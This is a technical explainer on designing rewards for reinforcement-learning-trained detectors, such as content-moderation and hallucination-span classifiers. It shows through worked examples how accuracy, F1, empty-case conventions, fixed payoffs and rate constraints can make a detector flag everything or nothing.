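# Reward design that keeps classifiers trained by reinforcement learning from flagging everything or nothing

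## How a detector is trained by reinforcement learning and how its flags are counted

A detector is a model that decides which items, or which parts of an item, to flag as having a given property. Social media companies run detectors over posts to find those that break their rules. Other detectors flag hallucinations (statements in a model's answer that its source documents do not support), objects in a photograph, the faulty step in a mathematical argument or bugs in code. The older way to build a detector is supervised training, in which developers show the model labelled examples and adjust it until its outputs match the labels. More recently, several research groups have added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or another model scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

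The score, or reward, largely determines how the trained detector behaves. A developer usually wants a detector that finds most faults and raises few false alarms, but several obvious ways to calculate the reward give high scores to one that flags nearly everything or nearly nothing.

### Counting flags

A detector that makes one yes/no decision per item can flag a bad item (a true positive, TP), flag a clean item (a false positive, FP), pass a bad item (a false negative, FN) or pass a clean item (a true negative, TN).

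Suppose there are 1,000 items, of which 50 are bad. The detector flags 50 items, and 25 of them are bad. It has therefore missed the other 25 bad items, raised 25 false alarms and correctly passed 925 clean items. The detector is mediocre, but its flags do depend on what the items contain.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Honest detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of items that truly deserve a flag | (TP + FN) / all items | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |
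| Flag rate | Share of items that the detector flags | (TP + FP) / all items | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 25 / 50 = 50% |
| Recall | Share of bad items that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 25 / 50 = 50% |
| False-positive rate | Share of clean items that the detector flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 25 / 950 = 2.6% |
| Accuracy | Share of decisions that are right | (TP + TN) / all items | 950 / 1,000 = 95% |
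| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 50% |

The same 1,000 decisions give an accuracy of 95% but a precision of only 50%. Accuracy is high because nearly all of the correct decisions are clean items that the detector passed, and a detector that flagged nothing would also be right 950 times. The false-positive rate also makes the detector look better than it is. Clean items outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging 2.6% of the clean items produces as many false alarms as true catches.

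F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. With a precision of 90% and a recall of 10%, the ordinary average is 50% and F1 is 18%.

A little algebra connects the rates. Precision times flag rate gives the true positives as a share of all items, and so does recall times base rate. It follows that

flag rate / base rate = recall / precision.

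Readers can therefore tell from any published precision and recall whether a detector flags too many items or too few. If recall is higher than precision, the detector flags more items than there are actual positives, and if recall is lower, it flags fewer.

Precision is undefined when the detector flags nothing, and recall is undefined when there is nothing to find, because each formula then divides zero by zero. A reward built from these measures therefore needs a rule for what reward to give in such cases, called the empty-case convention. These cases rarely arise when the measures are computed over 1,000 items, but they arise constantly when the measures are computed on a single item.

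### What the reward scores

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. A rollout is one answer sampled from the policy, and each rollout earns one reward. Precision over 1,000 items is measured across 1,000 decisions rather than for a single rollout, so the developer needs a rule that scores one answer about one item. The rule depends on the form of the detector's output.

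The simplest output is a yes/no verdict. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes moderation models at Meta that read a policy and a piece of content, reason in writing and end with a true-or-false decision. The basic reward is 1 if the decision matches the label and 0 otherwise. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reward for a judge of single steps in mathematical reasoning. Each step is labeled automatically by having a solver model finish the problem several times from that step. In the simplest version, the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer.

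Precision and recall are calculated over many verdicts, so they can't be calculated for a single one. Each verdict is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative, and the developer can choose only the reward for each of these outcomes. The 1-or-0 reward gives 1 for a true positive or a true negative and 0 for either error, so its average over a dataset is the accuracy.

One way to try to correct a bad flag rate after training is to adjust the threshold on the probability the model assigns to its verdict. Liu and colleagues set this threshold using held-out data, but found that the probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 because the written reasoning usually reveals the conclusion before the verdict. Moving the threshold therefore changes few decisions unless one first averages the probabilities over several sampled chains of reasoning, as they went on to do.

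Other detectors return a list of spans or boxes inside one item. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to list the passages of an answer that its source does not support. A single answer contains enough characters to judge that precision and recall are meaningful for it alone. A program locates each listed passage in the answer and counts characters. If 40 characters are unsupported and the detector marks 60, including 30 of the unsupported ones, precision is 30/60, recall is 30/40, and the rollout earns an F1 of 0.6. If the answer has no unsupported passage and the detector returns an empty list, the reward is 1.

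Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) use the same reward in *SOPO*, including the convention for empty cases. They point out that the reward can change sharply on short passages, where shifting the boundary by one token (a word or piece of a word) can take F1 from 1.0 to 0.2. *HalluScope* (2026) also scores each sampled list for coverage and precision, and adds rewards for correct format and for naming the right type of hallucination. In *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model lists labelled boxes around objects in an image, and a program compares them with the annotated boxes by mean average precision, a standard score for object detection.

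Su and colleagues use the same F1 formula for the training reward and the test metric, but correctly handled clean answers affect only the reward. They compute the reward for each rollout, and a detector that correctly returns an empty list for a clean answer earns the full reward of 1. For the test score, they pool character counts over the whole test set. The same empty list adds no characters to any of those counts, so it has no effect on the score.

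The third form of output is free-text criticism, where the detector explains what is wrong in prose. No program can match prose against a list of labels, so a person or another model has to grade it. Liu and colleagues use a judge model to check their moderation models' reasoning against a rubric (for instance, whether it compares two profile pictures in the way the policy requires) and return one number for the whole text. Some detectors mix the forms. The one in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) writes an explanation along with its verdict. Its rewards cover valid format, the correct decision, the correct fault type and freedom from repetition, but none of them directly scores whether the explanation is true.

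### From reward to advantage

A reward on its own does not say whether to make an answer more or less likely. For that the training algorithm needs a baseline, and the advantage is how much better a rollout scored than the baseline. Most of the detectors above learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the current policy produces a group of G rollouts: 64 in the original work, 8 in that of Shen and colleagues. If their rewards are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

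Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. The update then raises the probability of the rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, within a limit on how far one step may go.

Suppose a yes/no detector answers the same prompt eight times, six times correctly. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73.

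*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage compares a completion only with other completions for the same prompt. The detector's overall flag rate therefore doesn't enter the formula unless the developer adds it. Dividing by the standard deviation also undoes some attempts to reweight the reward. Many versions of GRPO add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which would somewhat limit how far the flag rate moves. Liu and colleagues set that penalty to zero, as did Shen and colleagues for object detection.

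The advantage is also a single number for the whole rollout. *BALTO* (2026), a paper on training models to hallucinate less, objects to giving every token of a response the same advantage, because a few unsupported words then cause the supported words around them to be penalized too. The same problem applies to detectors. If a rollout lists four correct spans and one wrong one, and the rest of its group scored higher, the update makes all five less likely.

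If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, both the numerator and the standard deviation are zero. Liu and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero. Dong and colleagues call these "zero-advantage" groups and worry mainly about wasted computation. The consequence is worse for a yes/no detector, because once it gives the same verdict in every rollout, right or wrong, every group has zero advantage and the reward no longer changes the detector.

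### Where supervised training differs

In supervised training, the loss compares the model's output with the label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If an item is bad and the model assigns "bad" a probability of 10%, the loss is about 2.3, and the update raises that probability even if the model would never have output "bad" by itself. Xiong and colleagues describe the older judges of reasoning steps as classifiers of this kind.

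Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that the policy produces. If a detector flags a certain bad item 10% of the time, it will never flag that item in 43% of groups of eight rollouts. All eight rollouts then receive a reward of 0, and the item provides no training signal. At a flagging probability of 1%, this happens in 92% of groups. So once a detector rarely flags, training has few chances to reward it for flagging. In *DeepSeekMath*'s comparison, supervised training gives equal weight to every example from a fixed dataset, while GRPO weights samples from the current model according to their reward.

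Developers use reinforcement learning despite the trouble mostly because labels cover only the verdict, not the reasoning that should lead to it. A reward on the final answer lets the model look for useful reasoning on its own. With a model of 7 billion parameters, Su and colleagues report an average F1 of 50.1 for supervised training and 54.2 for GRPO. Their supervised model wrote no reasoning, however, so the gap reflects both the training method and the added reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched supervised training on tens of thousands. Many developers use supervised training and reinforcement learning together. Dong and colleagues, for example, used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. They used 5,090 of its 15,090 training samples for initial supervised training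 and the other 10,000 for reinforcement learning.

### Trivial policies and drift

A trivial policy flags items without regard to their content. Flagging everything and flagging nothing are the simplest cases, but flagging at random is trivial too. A detector that flagged 300 of the 1,000 items at random would on average catch 15 of the 50 bad ones and flag 285 clean ones. Its recall and false-positive rate would both equal its flag rate, 30%, and its precision would equal the base rate, 5%. It could reach any level of recall by flagging more items.

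A detector over-flags or under-flags when it drifts during training towards flagging nearly everything or nearly nothing, though few detectors reach either extreme. In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, the supervised baseline had a precision of 57.5% and a recall of 59.9% on RAGTruth. GRPO training, which began from a supervised checkpoint, ended at 66.4% and 55.1%. If both scores are pooled over all characters, the ratio of recall to precision implies that the supervised model marked about 4% more text than the human annotators had, and the GRPO model about 17% less. The GRPO model therefore under-flagged, even though its F1 was higher. Su and colleagues also report that recall "gradually drops" under GRPO. The judge of Xiong and colleagues came closer to giving the same answer every time. In one of their datasets, 70.2% of the steps were labelled "correct", and in early experiments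 they saw that a model could score well by giving that answer in most cases.

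## What common rewards pay a detector that flags everything or nothing

The table compares several rewards using the earlier example of 1,000 items, 50 of them bad. It covers the honest detector, one that flags everything, one that flags nothing, and one that flags only the item it is most sure about. That single flag is assumed to be correct.

| Detector | Flags | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Plain average of precision and recall | F1 | Recall minus false-positive rate |
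|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Flag all | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.095 | 0 |
| Flag none | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0.95 | undefined | 0 by convention | 0 |
| Flag only the surest item | 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.951 | 0.51 | 0.039 | 0.02 |

The silent detector and the honest detector have the same accuracy. Flagging an extra group of items raises accuracy only if more than half of them are bad, and exactly half of the honest detector's flags are correct. The detector with one correct flag has the highest accuracy. The problem gets worse as positives become rarer. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets* explains that in web search, over 99.9% of documents are normally irrelevant to a query.

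On the plain average of precision and recall, the detector that flags everything and the one that makes a single safe flag both score higher than the one that does the actual job. Flagging everything guarantees a recall of 1, and a single safe flag guarantees a precision of 1. Either one is enough for half of the maximum score, however low the other metric is. A detector that does the actual job therefore has to score clearly above 0.5 to beat either shortcut.

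F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low for both detectors because it cannot exceed twice the smaller of the two. The detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.05, so its F1 stays below 0.10. The detector that flags one item has a recall of 0.02, so its F1 stays below 0.04. In an example from Stanford NLP, one document in 10,000 is relevant, and returning every document scores 50% on the ordinary average but 0.02% on the harmonic mean.

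Recall minus the false-positive rate (Youden's index) gives every trivial policy an expected score of zero, because random flagging has the same recall as false-positive rate. But it penalizes false alarms lightly. Each catch adds 1/50 to the score and each false alarm subtracts 1/950, so one catch offsets 19 false alarms. A detector that catches 40 of the 50 bad items and wrongly flags 200 of the 950 clean ones scores 0.59, well above the honest detector's 0.47, although five in six of its flags are wrong.

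### Where F1 fails

F1 does well in the table partly because bad items are rare. Random flagging at rate f, with base rate b, has a precision of b and a recall of f. Over a large data set its F1 is therefore

2bf / (b + f).

If the reward is F1, a detector that can't tell bad items from clean ones scores higher the more items it flags, so it does best by flagging everything. Its reward is then 2b / (1 + b), where b is the base rate of bad items. This is 0.095 at a base rate of 5%, 0.18 at 10% and 0.67 at 50%.

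Developers often balance their training data. Raising the share of bad items from 5% to 50% cuts the accuracy of a detector that flags nothing from 0.95 to 0.50, as intended, but it also raises the F1 of a detector that flags everything from 0.095 to 0.67. A detector with 60% precision and recall on the balanced data would have an F1 of 0.60, which is lower than the score for flagging everything.

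F1 also depends on which class the developer calls positive. If "clean" is the positive class in the 1,000-item example, the detector that calls every item clean scores slightly higher than the honest detector. The gap is less than 0.001, and both scores round to 0.974.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out which items a detector should flag if it wants the highest F1 over a data set. Their result follows from writing F1 in counts:

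F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 2TP / (number of flags + number of bad items).

Flagging one more item, which is bad with probability p, adds 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. The fraction rises if 2p is greater than the current F1. The best policy is therefore to flag every item whose probability of being bad is at least half of the best achievable F1. (This version of the formula also gives the silent detector its 0 in the table, where the harmonic mean is undefined.)

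The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1 the detector can reach, so it never exceeds 50% and falls as the detector gets worse. A detector whose best F1 is 0.9 should flag items that are at least 45% likely to be bad. If its best F1 is 0.2, it should flag items that are at least 10% likely to be bad. An uninformative detector gives every item the same probability, b, of being bad. Its threshold is b / (1 + b), which is below b, so it maximizes F1 by flagging everything.

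Lipton and colleagues found this behaviour in a real system. They trained a linear model to tag biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms and chose thresholds that maximised macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each term. The model then assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents. It had almost no information about platypuses, and its best F1 for the term was below 0.0005. The threshold was therefore about 0.0002, low enough for many documents to pass.

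Pooling the counts of all terms before computing one F1 (micro F1) has the opposite effect. Every term then shares one threshold, which depends mostly on the common terms, and the predicted probability of a rare term that the model cannot recognise never reaches that threshold. Lipton and colleagues showed that the best policy for such a term is to always predict it under macro F1 and never predict it under micro F1. Anyone who trains a detector for several types of fault has to make the same choice between macro and micro F1 when combining the scores.

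The threshold also makes each decision depend on the other items in the batch. The detector should flag an item with a 10% chance of being bad if it is the most suspicious item in the batch. But if every other item in a large batch has a 50% chance of being bad, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is close to 1/3, so the detector should not flag the same item.

These results concern expected scores, but on a finite sample, flagging almost nothing can score higher by luck. In a batch of 200 items with 10 bad ones, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.095, while a single correct flag gives 2/11, or 0.18. Lipton and colleagues calculated that a single flag has a constant chance of beating flagging everything as long as the sample has fewer than (1 − b)/b² items, where b is the base rate. That limit is 380 items at a base rate of 5% and almost a million at 0.1%. In their simulations,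 an uninformative model tuned on a million items went from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing as the base rate fell, although flagging everything was the best policy throughout. A developer who picks a threshold or checkpoint by its measured F1 could therefore end up with a detector that flags almost everything or almost nothing.

Weighting F1 towards precision helps only partly. F-beta, the weighted version, gives more weight to recall when β is above 1 and to precision when β is below 1. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) shows that its optimal threshold again depends on the best achievable score and cannot exceed 1/(1 + β²). That limit is 20% for β = 2 and 80% for β = 0.5. A more precise detector can therefore use a stricter threshold, but an uninformative one still does best by flagging everything. On balanced data it scores 0.56 with β = 0.5,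 compared with 0.67 for ordinary F1.

### The decision threshold from four payoffs

For yes/no verdicts, the developer sets four payoffs instead of an F1 reward, one for each outcome. Call them r_TP, r_FP, r_FN and r_TN. If an item is bad with probability p, a flag earns on average

p × r_TP + (1 − p) × r_FP,

and passing the item earns

p × r_FN + (1 − p) × r_TN.

Flagging pays better when p is above the decision threshold

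p* = (r_TN − r_FP) / [(r_TN − r_FP) + (r_TP − r_FN)].

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule in terms of costs, and *To do or not to do* (Olaya, Verbeke and colleagues, 2021) writes it with both benefits and costs. The rule depends only on how much more reward the detector gets for passing a clean item than for flagging it, and how much more it gets for flagging a bad item than for passing it.

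A language model that gives verdicts will treat some items alike because it can't tell them apart. For such a group, p is the share that is bad, and the model doesn't need to calculate it. If 30% of the group is bad and the threshold is 50%, passing the whole group gets more reward than flagging it.

| Reward | TP | FP | FN | TN | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A point for every correct verdict | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
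| A point for a catch, minus one for a false alarm | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Points for catches only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0%: flag all |
| A penalty for false alarms only | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 100%: flag none |
| 19 points for a catch, minus one for a false alarm | 19 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| False alarms cost 50 times as much as misses | 0 | −50 | −1 | 0 | 98% |

The two rewards at the top lead to the same decisions, yet a detector that flags nothing averages 0.95 under one and 0 under the other. A high score for a trivial policy is therefore not a sign of trouble by itself. How much the detector could improve on that score by looking at the items matters more, and that depends on the two differences. Elkan notes more generally that adding a constant to all four payoffs, or multiplying them by the same positive number, leaves the best decisions unchanged.

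He also gives two "reasonableness" conditions, which together require both differences to be positive. If flagging a clean item carries no penalty and catching a bad one earns a reward, the best policy is to flag everything. If catching a bad item earns nothing and a false alarm is penalized, the best policy is to flag nothing. Rewards that count only catches or only false alarms each break one of these conditions, and making the detector more skilled does not fix the problem.

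When both conditions are met, an uninformative detector flags everything if the base rate is above the threshold and nothing if it is below. A reward of 19 points for a catch sets the threshold at the example's 5% base rate, where flagging everything, flagging nothing and flagging at random all get the same average reward. Under Youden's index, these three strategies also tie at every other base rate, because its implied threshold always equals the base rate.

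Payoffs can also vary from item to item. In Elkan's example, a bank checking card transactions gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 in customer annoyance by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the whole amount by approving a fraudulent payment and earns 2% by approving a legitimate one. Under the formula, the bank should refuse a $10 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 40%. For a $1,000 payment the threshold is about 4%, so the bank should sometimes refuse it even when it is very probably legitimate.

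Fixed payoffs have a practical advantage over F1 because the threshold follows from numbers the developer chose, whereas with F1 it depends on how good the detector turns out to be. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends calculating the threshold from the costs when the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that items given a probability of 30% really are bad 30% of the time. For F-beta, the developer has to try many thresholds and keep the best. Olaya and colleagues also warn that the formula needs calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank items correctly.

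### When silence is the right answer

A detector that flags nothing may be responding correctly to its reward. Suppose the best a detector can do with the 1,000 items is to pick out 100 suspicious ones, of which 20 are bad. Those items are four times as likely to be bad as the average item, so the detector has learned something. But if it flags them, it makes 20 catches and 80 false alarms, and its accuracy drops from 0.95 to 0.89. Under a 50% threshold, it should flag none of them, because only 20% are bad.

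Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, study this effect for the classifier with the highest possible accuracy. They assume that each class follows a bell curve with the same spread. The share of rare items that the classifier misses is then

Φ(−d/2 + log(η)/d),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, η is the number of common items per rare item, and d measures how far apart the two classes are, with an adjustment for the amount of data. At a base rate of 5%, η is 19. With d = 4 the formula gives a recall of about 90%. With d = 2 recall is 32%, and with d = 1 it is below 1%, and the classifier flags fewer than one item in 1,000. Nothing has gone wrong in training here: this is the most accurate policy available. The bell-curve assumption is a strong one, but the authors also varied the class ratio in a genomic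 data set and report that the recall of several kinds of classifier fell broadly as the theory predicts.

High penalties for false alarms, like weak evidence, can make flagging nothing the best policy. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) sets the penalty for missing vandalism at 1 and considers penalties of up to 50 for flagging a good edit. At 50, the detector should leave an edit alone even if it is 97% likely to be vandalism, so a detector that is never more than 97% sure should flag nothing.

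Flagging nothing is a mistake only if the reward misstates how much harm each error does. If the reward reflects that harm correctly, only a better detector or easier cases will produce useful flags. If a missed fault does far more harm than the reward implies, the reward is badly designed. Elkan describes an earlier example of this problem with decision trees, which classify an item through a series of simple tests. When all classes but one are rare, a standard pruning method often reduces the tree to a single node that gives every item the common label. Elkan notes that such a classifier is useless if missing a rare case does great harm.

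Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because the detector is supposed to improve during training. Flagging nothing may be the best policy for a weak detector in the first hundred steps, even if flagging some items would work better once the detector had improved. But a detector that has stopped flagging entirely gets no further updates, so it cannot learn the better policy.

### F1 on a single item and the empty case

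A detector that lists spans or boxes can receive a separate F1 score for each item. The average of these scores differs from the F1 of the whole data set and can favour the opposite policy.

*On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* (Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues, 2013) defines F1 for one item's set of labels and sets 0/0 equal to 1. An empty list for a clean item therefore gets a reward of 1, as it does in the hallucination detector of Su and colleagues. Suppose an answer has ten passages of equal length, each with an independent 10% chance of being unsupported, and the detector knows nothing more. An empty list gets 1 if all ten passages are supported, which happens 35% of the time, and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.35. Listing all ten passages gets 0.17 on average and listing only some of them gets less, so the detector maximizes its expected reward by returning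 an empty list.

Pooling the counts from thousands of such answers before computing F1 gives a score of 0 for flagging nothing and 0.18 for flagging every passage. The detector's probability estimates for each passage are the same as before, but its best strategy is now to flag everything.

*Optimizing F-Measures* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2012) compares two ways to maximize F1. One uses the classifier with the best F1 over a very large data set, and the other chooses the set of flags with the highest expected F1 on a given group of items. The paper proves that, with accurate probabilities, the two score almost the same when the group is large. But an answer with ten passages is a small group. In small groups of independent items, the best choice is still to flag the k most suspicious items, but k may be zero, and a single fixed threshold is not enough to find it.

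Rewarding each passage for a correct yes/no label instead would not solve the problem if the developer cares about F1. Waegeman and colleagues show that, with more than two labels per item, the policy with the fewest label errors can fall short of the best expected F1 by as much as 0.5. They also caution that a method tuned to one way of averaging F1 usually does worse on the others.

The threshold formula shows how much depends on the empty-case convention. Let e be the reward for an empty list on a clean item, and let s be the average F1 that the detector earns when it does list something on a faulty item. An empty list on a faulty item earns 0, and so does any list on a clean item. The four payoffs are then s, 0, 0 and e, and the detector should list something only if the probability that the item contains a fault is above

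e / (e + s).

| Reward for an empty list on a clean item | Threshold when s = 0.8 | Threshold when s = 0.5 | Threshold when s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 71% |
| 0 | 0%: always flag | 0%: always flag | 0%: always flag |

With the usual reward of 1, the threshold for flagging is at least 50% and rises as the detector gets worse at locating faults, whereas the threshold under data-set F1 is at most 50% and falls. Training can therefore reward a span detector that locates faults poorly for flagging nothing, even if more flags would improve its score on the developer's test metric. The falling recall that Su and colleagues report fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The calculation also suggests that the incentive to flag nothing is strongest early in training, when s is lowest.

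The share of clean items also affects the reward. If 70% of the training answers are clean, a detector that always returns an empty list gets an average reward of 0.70. A detector that wrongly flags a quarter of the clean answers and gets 0.5 on each faulty one would average 0.675. The detector that flags nothing would therefore score higher, even though its pooled F1 on a test set would be 0.

Setting e to 0 removes the incentive to report nothing, but the detector then gets zero reward on a clean item whether or not it raises a false alarm. It should therefore always list something in case the item has a fault. Dropping clean items from the training data has the same effect.

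Rewards that average precision and recall on each item are even more sensitive to such choices. Suppose the developer sets recall to 1 when there is nothing to find. Precision for an empty list is zero divided by zero, so the developer must choose a value for that too. If it is 1, flagging nothing earns 1 on a clean item and 0.5 on a faulty one. A detector whose lists earn an average of 0.5 on faulty items then gains nothing by ever flagging. If it is 0, flagging nothing earns 0.5 on a clean item, the same as a false alarm, and 0 on a faulty one. The same detector then does best by flagging every item.

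Published rewards do not always define the score for an image with nothing to find. *MedMO* (Deria, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to draw boxes around lesions, cells and other findings in medical images. A program pairs the predicted boxes with the G annotated ones, adds up a quality score for each pair and divides by G. It then subtracts optional penalties for missed and surplus boxes, divided by G or by 1, whichever is larger, and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. When an image has no annotated box, the penalty is defined but the quality term is zero divided by zero. If the code treats that term as 0, the final reward is 0 whether or not the model draws false boxes, so false alarms go unpenalized. If the code treats it as 1, an empty answer gets a reward of 1 and each false box can lower it. The formula allows either reading, but the choice makes no difference if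 every training image contains something to find.

The same reward favors guessing on images that do contain findings. It penalizes surplus boxes only when they are unmatched, and a badly placed box can still be matched to a finding. For example, in a square image 1,000 pixels wide, a 100-by-100-pixel box that misses its target by 212 pixels both across and down does not overlap it at all. The pair still gets a quality score of about 0.53, because most of the score depends on distance relative to the size of the image. If another finding is likely, adding a guessed box will usually produce a higher reward than leaving it out.

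## How error weights and flag-rate constraints work, and when they fail to reach the model

A developer who uses fixed payoffs has to decide how heavily to penalize each error before training starts. It is often easier to set a limit, such as flagging at most 1% of clean posts or sending reviewers no more flags than they can read. Several training methods enforce such limits, mostly by searching for payoffs that satisfy them. In GRPO, however, standardization cancels many payoffs and penalties before they can affect the model.

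### Limits on rates

The Neyman–Pearson problem is to find the detector with the highest recall among those whose false-positive rate stays under a cap. *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* (Goh, Cotter and colleagues, 2016) suggests this formulation for data in which one class is much rarer than the other.

The best solution flags the most suspicious items first and stops when the false alarms reach the cap. For example, suppose a detector can sort the 1,000 items into only three groups and can't tell the items within a group apart.

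| Group | Items | Bad | Clean | Chance that an item is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong suspicion | 30 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Weak suspicion | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| No suspicion | 870 | 10 | 860 | 1.1% |

A 5% cap on the false-positive rate allows 47.5 false alarms on average. Flagging the whole strong group uses 10 of them, and the rest allow the detector to flag a random 47% of the weak group, which brings recall to 59%. A detector that maximized accuracy would flag only the strong group and have a recall of 40%.

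Goh and colleagues treat a limit on the false-positive rate as one example of a wider family of constraints. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues call these rate constraints in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018). A rate constraint limits a weighted sum of flag rates on chosen sets of items. Recall is the flag rate on bad items, and the false-positive rate is the flag rate on clean ones. Measuring the flag rate on all items, which both papers call coverage, requires no labels. A developer can therefore train on a convenient labelled set, perhaps one with far too many bad items, and constrain the flag rate on a large unlabelled sample of real traffic.

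The same scheme can enforce a precision of at least κ by requiring that true positives minus κ times the number of flags be zero or more. A detector that flags nothing meets this condition, since both terms are zero, so the objective has to provide an incentive to flag. *Scalable Learning of Non-Decomposable Objectives* (Eban, Schain and colleagues, 2016) does this by maximizing recall subject to a minimum precision. Even then, a high minimum can leave flagging nothing as the only option. In the example above, no group is more than 67% bad, so a detector that must have 80% precision can't flag anything.

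Training for accuracy and adjusting the threshold afterwards can give lower precision than training for the required recall from the start. Eban and colleagues show this with a small set of points that a straight line has to separate. The most accurate line is right 90% of the time, but moving it until recall reaches 95% lowers precision to 50%. A line chosen for 95% recall from the start has a precision of about 65%. Liu and colleagues found that moving the threshold changes few decisions for detectors that reason in writing.

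### How a limit becomes a price

The usual way to enforce a constraint is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which replaces the limit with an adjustable price. For the Neyman–Pearson problem, the detector earns one point per catch and pays μ points per false alarm. The price μ is the multiplier. Training alternates between improving the detector at the current price and updating the price:

μ ← max(0, μ + η × (false-positive rate − cap)),

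where η is a step size. The price rises while the detector breaks the cap and falls, but never below zero, while the detector stays under it. By the payoff formula, the decision threshold at price μ is μ / (1 + μ).

In the three-group example, let the cap be 5% and η be 0.1, and suppose the detector adapts fully after every change of price.

1. At a price of zero, false alarms are free. The detector flags everything, and its false-positive rate is 100%.
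2. The price jumps to 0.095, which puts the threshold at 8.7%. The detector stops flagging the 870 unsuspicious items, and the false-positive rate drops to 9.5%.
3. This is still above the cap, so the price creeps up by about 0.0045 per round. After roughly 35 more rounds it passes 0.25, and the threshold passes 20%.
4. The weak group no longer pays. The detector drops it, and the false-positive rate falls to 1.1%.
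5. The price now falls, the weak group becomes worth flagging again, and the cycle repeats.

Over many rounds the false-positive rate averages 5%, but no single round comes close to that. Cotter and colleagues warn that with neural networks, too, the method may have no stable point and may swing between solutions for ever. They suggest keeping several versions of the model and picking one at random for each item. With m constraints, m + 1 versions are enough. Here the developer would use the version from step 3 for 47% of items and the version from step 4 for the rest. A language model already samples its verdicts, so a single model could in principle learn to flag 47% of the weak group.

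Eban and colleagues make the link to error weights explicit. They alternate one step on the model with one step on the multiplier λ, and show that at any fixed λ the task is ordinary weighted classification. With a minimum precision of α, each positive example has a weight of

(1 + λ)(1 − α) / (λα)

relative to a negative one. If the loss counted errors exactly, this would put the decision threshold at λα / (1 − α + λ), which climbs from 0 towards α as the multiplier grows. A constraint is thus a way of finding error weights automatically, and anything that stops error weights from working will stop the constraint too.

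Supervised training has trouble with such constraints because a flag rate counts yes/no decisions. A tiny change to the model usually doesn't change the count, so there is no useful gradient. Goh and colleagues work around this with a classifier that flags at random, with a probability that changes smoothly. Cotter and colleagues substitute a smooth approximation only where they need a gradient. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it estimates the gradient of an average reward from sampled verdicts.

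However, if the penalty for flagging rises so high that no rollout contains a flag, lowering it again doesn't help, because there are no flagged rollouts to earn the better reward. The detector in step 5 recovers only because the example assumes that it adapts fully.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a paper on making chat models safer, argues that multiplier updates satisfy a constraint only on average over training and make training unstable. It instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only when a harmfulness score exceeds a threshold. Cotter and colleagues prefer constraints to penalties because the developer has to find the right weight for each penalty, and several penalties can interact unexpectedly. In their example, a requirement of 80% recall in India means the same thing however many other requirements there are.

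### Caps, floors and bands

A cap on the overall flag rate imposes a penalty λ on every flag, right or wrong. If the model also earns one point per correct verdict, the penalty raises the decision threshold from 50% to (1 + λ)/2. A penalty of 0.5 gives a threshold of 75%, and at a penalty of 1 or more, flagging never earns a higher expected reward than not flagging.

A cap on the flag rate has no effect on a detector that already flags too little. When trained for accuracy, the detector in the example flags only the strong group, which is 3% of all items. This is below a 5% cap, so the penalty for flagging stays at zero.

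A floor instead adds a bonus to the reward for each flag, and the bonus rises until the flag rate is high enough. With a floor of 5%, the bonus has to reach 0.6 before the threshold falls to 20% and the weak group becomes worth flagging. The detector then flags all 30 strong items and 20 weak ones. It catches 24 bad items instead of 20 but raises 16 more false alarms.

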